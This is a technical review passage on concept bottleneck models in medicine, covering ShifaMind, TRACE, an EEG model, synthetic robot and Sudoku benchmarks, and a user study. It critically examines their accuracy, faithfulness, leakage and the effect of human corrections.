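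### ShifaMind: diagnosis codes from hospital notes

Hospitals assign each admission a set of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) for billing and research. In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) trained a model to assign the 50 most common usable codes based on discharge summaries. They used 113,918 admissions from the MIMIC-IV database and tested the model on 17,088 of them.

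The model has 160 concepts, such as "fever", "insulin" and "diabetes". A rule-based program, not a clinician, labelled them, marking a concept as present if its name appeared in the note without a nearby negation such as "denies" or "no evidence of".

The prediction takes four steps:

1. A language model converts the note into one vector per word or word fragment, plus a summary vector, p_t. Each has 768 numbers.
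2. Each concept has a query, a learned vector that starts from the concept's name. The query assigns weights to the words in the note and collects a weighted average of information from them.
3. The model averages the 160 results into a single vector, p_c, also with 768 numbers.
4. A small network computes a gate, g, from p_t and p_c. The gate has 768 values between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies each number in p_c by the matching value. After rescaling, a linear layer converts the product into the 50 codes.

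In symbols, the input to that last layer is

z = LayerNorm(g ⊙ p_c)

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. This is the "multiplicative bottleneck".

A separate head computes the 160 concept scores that the user sees, directly from the summary vector:

ĉ = σ(W_c p_t + b_c)

Sved and Lu state that the head producing these scores is "not used in the diagnosis pathway", so if a coder changed the "diabetes" score from 0.9 to 0, every predicted code would stay the same. Like the knee model that predicted concepts as a side task, ShifaMind fails the route test more completely than a concept embedding model, whose displayed scores at least control how its vectors are mixed.

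#### Do the codes depend on concepts in some other way?

The summary vector can pass a lot of information to the codes through the 768 adjustable gates that multiply p_c. If a number in p_c is 0.5 for two patients, gates of 0.1 and 0.9 turn it into 0.05 and 0.45. Sved and Lu argue that the design has no bypass, because the vector reaches the codes only by scaling p_c. The note could not affect the prediction if p_c were zero, but in practice p_c is not zero.

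Training does not force the "fever" query to look for fever, either. The concept labels train the separate head, not the queries, and another part of the loss pulls p_c towards the unrestricted summary vector. Averaging the 160 results also hides what each concept contributed. Sved and Lu acknowledge that they have not validated the queries as detectors of the named concepts.

#### Accuracy

The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 50 codes, so rare codes count as much as common ones. LAAT is a black-box model that learns which words matter for each code.

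| Model | Macro-F1 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LAAT | 0.711 | 0.947 |
| ShifaMind | 0.712 | 0.942 |
| ShifaMind with p_t in place of p_c | 0.689 | 0.936 |
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.164 | 0.699 |

ShifaMind matched the best black-box model on F1 and ranked patients very slightly less well. The version without concept queries (third row) still reached 97% of the full model's F1, so the queries add little. Even that small gain is uncertain because each model was trained only once.

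The result in the last row is suspiciously poor, so it may not show that single-number scores severely hurt performance on this task. Several concepts are nearly the same as a code, including "gout", "copd" and "dnr" (do not resuscitate), so 160 scores should be enough to predict many of the 50 codes.

One of Sved and Lu's measurements suggests that the plain model's head had barely trained. The weights connecting the 160 scores to a code had an average norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 0.645, or about 0.05 per weight. PyTorch, a standard neural network library, by default starts a layer of this shape with random weights whose norm is about 0.58. Sved and Lu trained both models for five passes through the data at a learning rate typical for adjusting a pre-trained language model, which may be too low for a new head that receives only scores between 0 and 1. Until someone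 tunes the plain bottleneck separately, the gap of 0.55 is not a reliable estimate of how much performance is lost by using single scores.

#### What the interpretability tests measure

Sved and Lu compared ShifaMind with the plain bottleneck on three measures. The first is the share of true codes that a model both assigned and supported with at least one correctly detected related concept. ShifaMind reached 70.4% and the plain model 14.7%. This difference comes almost entirely from how many of the true codes each model assigned, which was 76.1% for ShifaMind and 16.2% for the plain model. Among the codes they assigned correctly, roughly 92% of ShifaMind's had a supporting concept (70.4/76.1), compared with 91% of the plain model's (14.7/16.2).

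The second measure is the share of true codes found when the note mentions a related concept (83.6% versus 36.1%). It doesn't use the displayed scores, and anyone could calculate it for a black-box model. The third measure is how strongly the codes respond to small changes in the vector that enters the prediction stage, a property that every neural network has.

For each of 917 correct diagnoses, Sved and Lu also masked the note's words for the five concepts most correlated with that diagnosis. The probability of the diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, while the probabilities of the patient's other diagnoses fell by 0.020. ShifaMind therefore responds to relevant words. A good black-box model should too, since masking "hypertension" removes the best evidence for the hypertension code. They could have learned more about the effect of the concept design by repeating the experiment on LAAT.

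### TRACE: has the brain tumour grown?

Glioblastoma, a brain cancer, nearly always grows back, so doctors scan patients repeatedly. In *TRACE*, Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026) built a model that compares two MRI scans of the same patient and assigns one of four categories from RANO 2.0 (Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology), the standard criteria for judging whether treatment is working.

| Category | Change in tumour volume | Change in diameter product |
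|---|---|---|
| Complete response | No measurable tumour | No measurable tumour |
| Partial response | Falls by at least 65% | Falls by at least 50% |
| Stable disease | In between | In between |
| Progressive disease | Rises by at least 40% | Rises by at least 25% |

The diameter product is the tumour's two largest perpendicular diameters on one scan slice, multiplied together. Either measurement can determine the category, and a new lesion also counts as progression.

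TRACE arranges its concepts in the order a radiologist would use them. A neural network estimates the tumour's size on each scan, and fixed formulas then compute the percentage changes and a yes-or-no flag for each threshold. The time between scans and the presence of a new lesion enter directly, without going through the network. If the network estimates 10 cm³ on the first scan and 13 cm³ on the second, the growth is 30%, which counts as stable. If a radiologist then corrects the second volume to 15 cm³, the formulas update the growth to 50% and turn on the progression flag, whereas an ordinary bottleneck would leave the old flag in place.

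Tarek and colleagues list 12 concepts in their method description but report results for 18. The longer list separates tumour that lights up with contrast dye ("enhancing") from tumour that does not, and adds absolute changes in size.

The network's task is partly unnecessary. Its input includes an automatically drawn outline of the tumour, and the researchers calculated the true sizes from these outlines. They could have passed those sizes to the formulas and avoided the network's errors.

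TRACE's bottleneck is also wider than it appears in the diagram of measurements. The head receives the vector from which the network computed each size estimate. Tarek and colleagues argue that no image features can bypass the concepts, but acknowledge that these vectors "may carry residual information beyond the scalar concept value".

#### Task accuracy

The LUMIERE dataset has 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients, and 64% of the pairs show progressive disease. Tarek and colleagues divided the patients into five groups and left out one group at a time. The figures are averages and standard deviations across the groups.

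| Method | Macro-F1, four categories |
|---|---|
| Best published black-box model | 0.616 ± 0.048 |
| Two other black-box models | 0.505 ± 0.098 and 0.500 ± 0.080 |
| TRACE | 0.477 ± 0.123 |
| RANO thresholds applied to the true concept values | 0.346 ± 0.038 |
| Bottleneck with automatically discovered concepts | 0.254 ± 0.040 |
| RANO thresholds applied to the predicted concept values | 0.238 ± 0.041 |

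TRACE scored 0.02 to 0.14 below the black-box models. Those models differ from TRACE in many ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of the bottleneck alone. TRACE's score may also be too high, because the researchers kept the version from each training run that scored best on the validation patients and describe no separate test set.

In the fourth row, the written thresholds agree poorly with the experts even with perfect measurements, missing 41% of progressive cases and all 26 complete responses. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the experts also considered steroid use, clinical decline and disease too small to measure. The concept set is therefore incomplete, yet TRACE did better than the thresholds. Its head may have learned a better rule from the same measurements or used other image information in the vectors. Training a head on the true concept values alone would help distinguish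 these explanations.

To find out which parts of the design matter, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Variant | Macro-F1, group 4 only |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.696 |
| Without training for consistent predictions after corrections | 0.354 |
| Flat list of concepts, with no fixed formulas | 0.355 |
| Same concept order, but the network predicts the changes and flags | 0.321 |

These large drops were measured only on group 4, by far the full model's best group. The full model scored between 0.359 and 0.523 on the other four, and the lowest of those scores is about the same as the reduced versions' scores on group 4. Repeating the comparison on all five groups would show whether the fixed formulas help in general.

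#### Concept accuracy and influence

The next table shows how well TRACE predicts some of its concepts and how much each one affects the result. Errors are in standard deviations, and always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.8 for a bell-shaped distribution. Influence is how much the predicted probabilities shift when the concept changes from a low value to a high one.

| Concept | Prediction quality | Influence |
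|---|---|---|
| Change in non-enhancing volume (%) | Error 0.69 | 0.195 |
| Change in diameter product (%) | Error 0.84 | 0.170 |
| Diameter product, first scan | Error 0.86 | 0.143 |
| Enhancing volume, second scan | Error 0.30 | 0.127 |
| Progression flag from diameters | 39.9% correct | 0.111 |
| Progression flag from volume | 99.0% correct | 0.053 |

The model relies heavily on concepts it predicts badly. The diameter flag is wrong more than half the time but has twice the influence of the volume flag. Tarek and colleagues' own influence figures do not support their assumption that the model relies more on volume than the RANO criteria imply. The volume flag's 99% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the flag is on.

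#### Corrections

Correcting TRACE's concepts often made its predictions worse. When the researchers replaced randomly chosen concepts with their true values, macro-F1 averaged 0.392 over one to eight corrections, compared with 0.477 without any. They attribute the drop to inconsistencies between corrected and uncorrected concepts, which the fixed formulas were supposed to prevent. The formulas may have failed to do so because the experiment also overwrote the flags and percentages without changing the measurements behind them.

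Correcting concepts in a carefully chosen order gave better results, with an average of 0.576. But the researchers ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one improved predictions on the same patients, which requires knowing the right answers. In a second run, reported in the paper's appendix, macro-F1 stayed at 0.481 from zero to six corrections, even with ordered corrections. The paper does not explain why the two results differ. In TRACE, a correction to a concept can carry through consistently to the prediction, but a radiologist cannot yet count on it to help. For one patient, it did help, changing the prediction from complete response to progressive disease, which was correct.

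### An EEG model that predicts from selected evidence

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Specialists check when an abnormality occurs and which electrodes pick it up. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, built a bottleneck around those two questions. It is related to concept bottlenecks but isn't one, because it has no named concepts.

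A frozen, pre-trained network first converts the recording into a grid of vectors, one for each electrode in each time segment. The new part of the model assigns each time segment and each electrode a gate between 0 and 1. It then computes two weighted summaries, one across time and one across electrodes. The classifier receives only 64 numbers that combine these summaries.

#### The product-of-experts rule

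Two small networks, called experts, each turn one summary into a belief about the 64 numbers. A belief consists of a mean, μ, and a variance, σ², for each number, and a small variance means the expert is confident. The model multiplies the two beliefs together with a neutral starting belief, or prior, that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For each number, the combined mean is

μ = (α_t μ_t/σ_t² + α_c μ_c/σ_c²) / (1 + α_t/σ_t² + α_c/σ_c²)

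where t stands for time, c stands for electrodes (channels), and each α is a discount between 0 and 1.

Suppose the time expert has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, the electrode expert has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and both discounts are 0.5. The weights are 0.5/0.5 = 1 for time, 0.5/1 = 0.5 for electrodes, and 1 for the prior. The combined mean is (1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1)/2.5 = 0.6. The time expert has 40% of the total weight, the electrode expert 20% and the prior 40%.

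The discounts are needed because both experts summarise the same recording, so counting their beliefs in full would count shared evidence twice. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the right discount is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors. This discount is 1 for independent experts and approaches 0.5 for identical ones. When the model learned its own discounts, they settled near 0.5.

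#### What the audits found

Because the rule keeps the two sources separate until the last step, researchers can remove one and measure how much accuracy falls. For detecting abnormal recordings, accuracy fell by 30 percentage points without the electrode expert and by 23 without the time expert. For staging Alzheimer's disease, it fell by less than 3 points when either one was removed.

Overriding the gates tests whether their values matter. For depression, lowering every time gate from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced accuracy by 44 points. For cerebrovascular disease, closing the time gates completely reduced accuracy by only 7 points, although the model had set them all to nearly 1, which would suggest that every moment of the recording was essential.

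Wang and colleagues also masked parts of the recording in the order given by the gates. The ranking of time segments was useful on all six tasks, but the ranking of electrodes was useful only for abnormality detection and depression, so a map of "important electrodes" would often be misleading.

The bottleneck can carry much more information than the diagnosis requires. A training penalty limits how much can pass, but for abnormality detection the limit was about 63 bits (43.9 nats), and a yes-or-no diagnosis needs at most 1 bit. In a related analysis of a bottlenecked model, a classifier identified the patient from the 64 numbers 21% of the time and from the electrode gates 31% of the time, compared with 0.4% by chance. The final predictions contained almost no information about the patient's identity.

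For five tasks, the researchers also recorded in advance the electrode pattern they expected from the medical literature. The gates matched it for abnormality, depression and cerebrovascular disease, but not for seizures or Alzheimer's staging. For seizures, the model favoured central and rear electrodes over the expected temporal and frontal ones. For Alzheimer's staging, nearly all the gates were open. A model can therefore select evidence that a specialist would not, even when it uses that evidence exactly as designed.

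#### Accuracy

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. All three models use the same frozen network. The middle model has the same gates but passes both summaries directly to the classifier.

| Task | Linear classifier | Gates, no bottleneck | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal recording | 79.0% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Type of event (six classes) | 46.7% | 46.8% | 48.8% |
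| Seizure | 74.2% | 75.1% | 76.4% |
| Alzheimer's staging (four classes) | 28.5% | 31.3% | 38.5% |
| Depression | 54.2% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 56.8% | 57.4% | 58.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on these tasks. Its advantage over the middle model was mostly small, and the larger gain in Alzheimer's staging varied a lot between training runs. For depression and cerebrovascular disease, the full model was not far above the 50% expected by chance, while a different black-box model reached 65.7% and 64.2%.

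### Comparing the three systems

The three systems kept most or all of a black-box model's accuracy, but none did so with a bottleneck of single named scores, so their results don't show how much accuracy such a bottleneck would lose. Only ShifaMind has a direct comparison, and its plain bottleneck was probably undertrained.

| System | What reaches the classifier | Accuracy against black-box models | Faithfulness tests |
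|---|---|---|---|
| ShifaMind | 768 unnamed numbers; the 160 displayed scores do not reach it | Equal to the best (macro-F1 0.712 versus 0.711) | Support from related concepts, sensitivity of the codes, masking words; no corrections to scores |
| TRACE | A vector for each size estimate, plus single numbers for the other concepts | 0.02 to 0.14 lower in macro-F1 | Concept accuracy, influence of each concept, corrections |
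| EEG model | 64 unnamed numbers | 0.3 to 7.2 points higher than the same network without the bottleneck; from 6.9 lower to 2.2 higher than the best alternative | Removing experts, overriding gates, masking the recording, comparison with expected brain regions |

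## Tests on data whose true concepts are known

Correcting TRACE's concept scores often made its predictions worse. The cause could have been the model's design, an incomplete set of concepts or errors in the concept labels, and researchers can rarely tell which from real patient data. With artificial data, they can choose which concepts determine the outcome, label them perfectly, and then introduce one fault at a time.

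### The medical datasets behind most studies

Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020, and 72 of them used the same collection of bird photographs. Five of the ten most popular datasets are medical.

| Dataset | Task | Images | Concepts | Papers | Problems with the concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | Noisy, subjective |
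| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | Subjective |
| CheXpert | Abnormalities on chest X-rays | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| Osteoarthritis Initiative | Severity of knee arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | Missing (noise could not be checked) |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 | Subjective |

Noisy labels contain mistakes or record the annotator's uncertainty. Labels are missing when nobody recorded a value. In CheXpert, for example, a finding that the radiologist's report doesn't mention may still have been present. A concept is subjective if competent people can disagree about whether it is present.

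These problems undermine the tests of faithfulness. If a label is wrong, a correct score counts as an error, and a simulated correction replaces that score with the wrong label. Nobody knows whether the listed concepts are complete, so a researcher can't tell a model that ignores its concepts from one that lacks the concepts it needs.

### Robots built from known concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues therefore created a dataset of cartoon robots, adapted from a psychology experiment. Each robot is either a "Glorp" or a "Drent". There are 7,680 robots, which differ in nine body parts, and the researchers can draw each one in 71 colour schemes. They compute a total, s, from the robot's features:

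s = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × (pointy feet) − 3 × (knees) − 2 × (elbows) − 16.5

Each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is 1/(1 + e^(−4.2s)). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet and knees has s = 6 + 6 + 8 − 3 − 16.5 = 0.5, which gives an 89% probability that it is a Glorp. Adding elbows lowers s to −1.5, so the robot is almost certainly a Drent.

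The researchers can change each part of this process:

- *Randomness in the outcome.* A multiplier smaller than 4.2 makes the outcome less predictable from the features. At 4.2, a model that knew every feature would be right 99% of the time.
- *Missing labels.* They can delete each concept label with the same probability, p, or make the gaps depend on the true value, with a probability of 1.5p if the concept is present and 0.5p if it is absent. With p = 20%, a label would be missing for 30% of robots with knees and 10% of those without. The gaps in the knee labels also depended on the true values.
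- *Hidden concepts.* Smaller images make some parts hard to see. In a text version, a description can mention that a robot has feet without giving their shape.

In the main experiment, the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the encoder predicted whether a robot had knees no better than chance. The researchers also did not label elbows as a concept, so even their best concept set was slightly incomplete.

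### When the bottleneck beats a black-box model

A bottleneck that is less accurate by itself may still be the better choice if people can correct it. Skirzyński and colleagues measure this with the gain:

Gain = P[f(t(g(x))) = y] − P[b(x) = y]

The bottleneck is still f(g(x)), b is the black-box model, and t replaces some of the scores with corrected values. The first term is the bottleneck's accuracy after corrections, and the second is the black-box model's accuracy, which was 88% for the robots.

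The next table gives the plain bottleneck's accuracy with four concept sets. The researchers corrected concepts only for robots where a correction had a reasonable chance of changing the prediction. The "expert" in the last column is a simulation that gets each concept right 80% of the time.

| Concept set | No corrections | At most one true value | All true values | All values from the simulated expert |
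|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule, except elbows | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Concepts listed from the training robots | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% | 55.4% |

With the right concepts and perfect corrections, the bottleneck gained about four percentage points. A single correction per robot provided nearly all of that gain, because the selection method targets the concepts most likely to change the prediction.

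The second row simulates annotators who have to work out the concepts from examples. The rule depends on whether feet are pointy or flat, but there are ten foot shapes, and only six appeared in training. The annotators' list has one concept for each of those six. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four shapes, so all six foot concepts were correctly marked "absent" and the model had no information about their feet. After all concept scores were corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Its gain was about −2 points, and no correction could have helped, because the missing concept had no score to correct.

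Three more flexible designs also failed to beat the black-box model with this list, although their predictions can use image information that bypasses the concept scores. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept with vectors, encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, and a probe trained on robots with those feet predicted the shape with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on familiar feet were only 30–90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, so the head, which was also trained only on familiar feet, could make little use of the information.

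#### Who makes the corrections

When the simulated expert made at most one correction per robot, the bottleneck model reached 88.6%, slightly better than the black-box model. When the expert corrected every concept, the result fell to 86.0%, because the expert sometimes replaced correct scores with wrong ones.

The researchers then had a small 2025 language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, make the corrections. It too was right about 80% of the time overall, but the bottleneck reached only 83.9% with one correction, slightly worse than with none. The language model made most of its mistakes on knees, the concept that most needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the results switched as well, to 88.5% with the language model and 84.0% with the expert. A doctor's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be,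 because they need to be accurate on the concepts that the encoder gets wrong.

#### The cost of fixing a weight's sign

ConceptNeuro penalised weights with an unexpected sign, and the clinicians working with HACHI rejected concepts for the same reason. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this kind of rule by forbidding a negative weight on knees, although the true weight is negative. A developer might plausibly make this mistake, since both kinds of robot can have knees. Under this rule, training set the weight to zero.

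Without corrections, the restricted model was more accurate than the unrestricted one because it no longer relied on a score that was little better than a guess. But correcting every concept improved the restricted model by only 1 or 2 points and the unrestricted model by about 8, which made the unrestricted model more accurate. A developer who checked only the uncorrected predictions would have kept the harmful rule.

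#### A task with a known rule

In a second benchmark, models check whether a completed Sudoku is valid. Each of the 27 concepts records whether one row, column or block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. A model may leave a board to a human, but it has to be correct on 99% of the boards it judges. The plain bottleneck judged 80% of the boards, while the black-box model judged 3%. The bottleneck probably did better because it learned the 27 checks separately from the rule for combining them. The black-box model had to learn everything at once from 600 training boards.

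This advantage depends on accurate concepts. When the researchers reduced the image resolution, concept accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. The bottleneck then judged only 59% of the boards.

Building the validity rule into a model also protects it from errors in the outcome labels. When the researchers flipped 30% of these labels in training, the black-box model lost about 20 points of accuracy, a bottleneck with a learned head lost about five, and a bottleneck with the rule built in lost none.

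Some diagnoses have a similar structure, such as ARDS, which is diagnosed only when all its criteria are met. But the labels also have to follow the rule, and the experts' judgements in the brain tumour study often did not.

### Testing a model with its own answers

In the last two rows of the robot table, supplying the true concept values made the predictions worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's concept scores with its own present-or-absent answers. A score of 0.7 for "knees", for example, became the value for "present", so no concept switched between present and absent. For the model with CLIP's labels, accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 11 points, compared with 15 when they supplied the true values. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the exact scores, which must have contained information beyond whether the concept was present.

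This test is useful in medicine because it needs no concept labels. For example, one could round each COMPASS score to "high" or "low" and measure how much accuracy falls. The result would be harder to interpret, though, because the amount of a cell type varies continuously, and rounding would also discard some of that legitimate information.

The same pattern appeared with real skin photographs from Derm7pt. A bottleneck trained on clinicians' concept labels was 69.0% accurate and one whose concepts came from CLIP was 69.7% accurate, so an ordinary accuracy comparison would not have distinguished them. Correcting every concept raised the clinician-labeled model's accuracy to 83.8%. The CLIP model's accuracy fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections and returned only to 68.8% when every concept was corrected.

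### A low leakage score from a model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues also measured leakage, with CTL measuring extra information about the outcome and ICL measuring extra information about other concepts. All the models below used the concepts listed from the training robots. Each leakage figure comes from one training run, and each accuracy is an average over ten runs.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy, no corrections | Accuracy, all true values |
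|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

The energy-based model makes its first prediction directly from the image, without using its concept scores, and switches to the concepts only when somebody corrects one. Going by CTL and ICL alone, it still looks the most faithful, because its scores contain almost no hidden information.

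Correcting the concepts reveals the switch. With CLIP's concept labels, the energy-based model's accuracy fell from 83.8% before any correction to 66.2% after at most one. Supplying its own answers reduced accuracy on the affected robots by 45 percentage points. A low CTL is therefore evidence of a good explanation only if the model has passed the route test. ShifaMind, for example, fails that test regardless of how little its displayed scores leak.

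A higher CTL does not prove that a model uses the extra information either. The plain bottleneck in this table had a CTL of 0.052, but rounding its scores did not change its accuracy, so its predictions did not depend on fine differences between the scores.

### Learning concepts from another dataset

A hospital with no concept labels for its own images can borrow them from another dataset. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze a trained network. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images, each with one image that shows the concept and one that does not, and compute their embeddings. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept's vector, v, is at right angles to this boundary, and a new image with embedding e gets the score

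score = (e · v) / (v · v)

For example, if v = (3, 4) and e = (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4)/(9 + 16) = 0.4. The concept vectors together form the concept projection. The developers then train a simple head on the scores.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested their bottleneck on skin lesions, learning eight concepts from Derm7pt and using them to classify photographs in two other datasets as benign or malignant. The bottleneck's AUROC was 0.947 on the first dataset, compared with 0.963 for the original network, and 0.736 on the second, compared with 0.821. The second result is a substantial loss, although they describe the bottleneck as matching the original network on both datasets. Adding a direct connection from the embedding to the prediction raised the second AUROC to 0.801, but the model then failed the route test.

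The head's weights agreed with medical knowledge. For instance, a "blue-whitish veil" counted towards malignancy. But neither dataset had concept labels, so the researchers could not check whether the score detected such veils in the photographs.

Developers still use frozen embeddings in this way. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) uses embeddings of lung scans to score eight attributes of a nodule, such as shape and margin, and predicts malignancy from those scores and the nodule's size.

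#### When the images differ

Schmalwasser and colleagues studied the effect of borrowed images that look different from the ones the model is meant for. They used no medical data, only artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. The task was to assign pictures of single objects to one of 36 classes. They learned the concepts from four different sets of images and tested each version with two heads, one trained on the concept scores in the usual way and one that applied the true rule linking concepts to classes.

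| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task's images | Task accuracy, trained head | Task accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all showing the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one showing it | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

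In the last row, the concepts were 98% accurate on the images they came from, and the model classified every object correctly. But applying the correct rule to the scores at face value would have given the right answer only 21% of the time. The model's accuracy didn't reveal this problem because the trained head had learned to decode whatever the scores contained.

The 70% concept accuracy in the second row is less worrying than it looks. The concept vectors pointed in almost exactly the right directions, so the scores probably ranked the images correctly and only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong. A hospital could correct the cut-off with a few labelled cases.

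#### Estimating the damage without concept labels

The researchers also looked for a warning sign that a hospital could measure without labels. A result from earlier work limits how large the concept error on the new images can be:

error on new images ≤ error on borrowed images + d/2 + Ω + λ

Here d measures how different the two sets of embeddings are, Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single projection could achieve on both datasets. To estimate d, they trained a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and computed d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate. This gives d = 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (ε = 0.5) and d = 1.6 when it is wrong 10% of the time.

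In that second case, d/2 is already 0.8, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. The estimate is more useful for comparing datasets. On the artificial images, its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9. A similar test with bird photographs gave a correlation above 0.85, but used only two datasets.

The method assumes that a concept has the same definition everywhere, which makes λ small. That assumption may be false in medicine. If two hospitals grade joint space narrowing by different standards, their X-rays could look identical to the classifier while their labels disagree.

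#### Random and systematic labelling errors

Another option is to have a model label the hospital's own images. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the pattern of labelling errors matters more than their number. When they flipped 25% of the true labels at random, the projection they trained was still 98% accurate. These flips lower the average label from 1 to 0.75 when a concept is present and raise it from 0 to 0.25 when it is absent, so a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the two.

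Systematic errors do not average out. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the projection learns to detect water instead of boats. With labels from CLIP, concept accuracy was 56%. With labels from Grounding DINO, it was 85%, but applying the true rule to those scores gave the right class only 4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Grounding DINO often missed concepts, but most concepts are absent from any one picture, so marking too many as absent can still give a high concept accuracy.

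The keyword labels in ShifaMind could contain the same kind of error, because a program that searches for a concept's name will consistently miss patients whose doctors described the condition in other words.

#### Wrong scores without leakage

Scores can be unfaithful even if they contain no hidden information. For example, a T cell score made of random noise would leak nothing but still fail to measure T cells. When Schmalwasser and colleagues used the true rule as the head, one standard leakage measure was zero by definition for all four sets of concept images, including the set that produced 21% accuracy.

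A second measure is how much information the scores add about the outcome once the true concepts are known. It ranged only from 0.0040 to 0.0048 because the true concepts determine the class in this dataset, leaving nothing for the scores to add, however poor they are. Conversely, the projection learned from the task's own images measured every concept perfectly, but the trained head still used additional information in its scores. Developers therefore need to measure concept accuracy and leakage separately.

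### Do people make better decisions with concept scores?

All the corrections described so far came from dataset labels or simulations. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested bottleneck models with 705 members of the UK public, recruited online, rather than with clinicians.

In the first study, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the second, 342 participants decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of support. The models had six concepts, and the researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two.

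| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| The prediction and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with the option to change concepts | 83% | 83% |

Concepts clearly helped people compared with no support. The evidence that they helped more than a prediction alone is weaker, because none of the overall differences between the three kinds of AI support was statistically significant. Concepts did make people less likely to follow the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts judged correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its prediction.

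About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, that group's accuracy on birds was 86%, higher than the 79% for people shown only the model's prediction, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The people who used the feature may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. However, effort may help more when the concepts are easy to see.

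Participants mostly used corrections as intended, but sparingly. On birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On emails, where the concepts were more subjective, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and judgements that involved a correction were no more accurate than the others. Simulated corrections, like those in the knee experiment, show how much a model could gain, but it will gain much less if people leave two-thirds of the errors alone.

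Changing concepts may also have made people slightly more sceptical. In both studies, participants who changed concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice, but their overall trust did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

These results may not carry over to clinicians, who know more about the task and face greater consequences if they are wrong. An earlier study included people with dermatology expertise, but Bogani and colleagues point out that all of its participants could see and change the concepts, so it could not separate the benefit of concepts from that of AI support in general. They conclude that bottleneck models are most likely to help when people find the task difficult and can easily recognise the concepts. Many medical tasks are difficult enough, but the condition on concepts is harder to meet. Skirzyński and colleagues classed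 the concepts in four of the five medical datasets as subjective.
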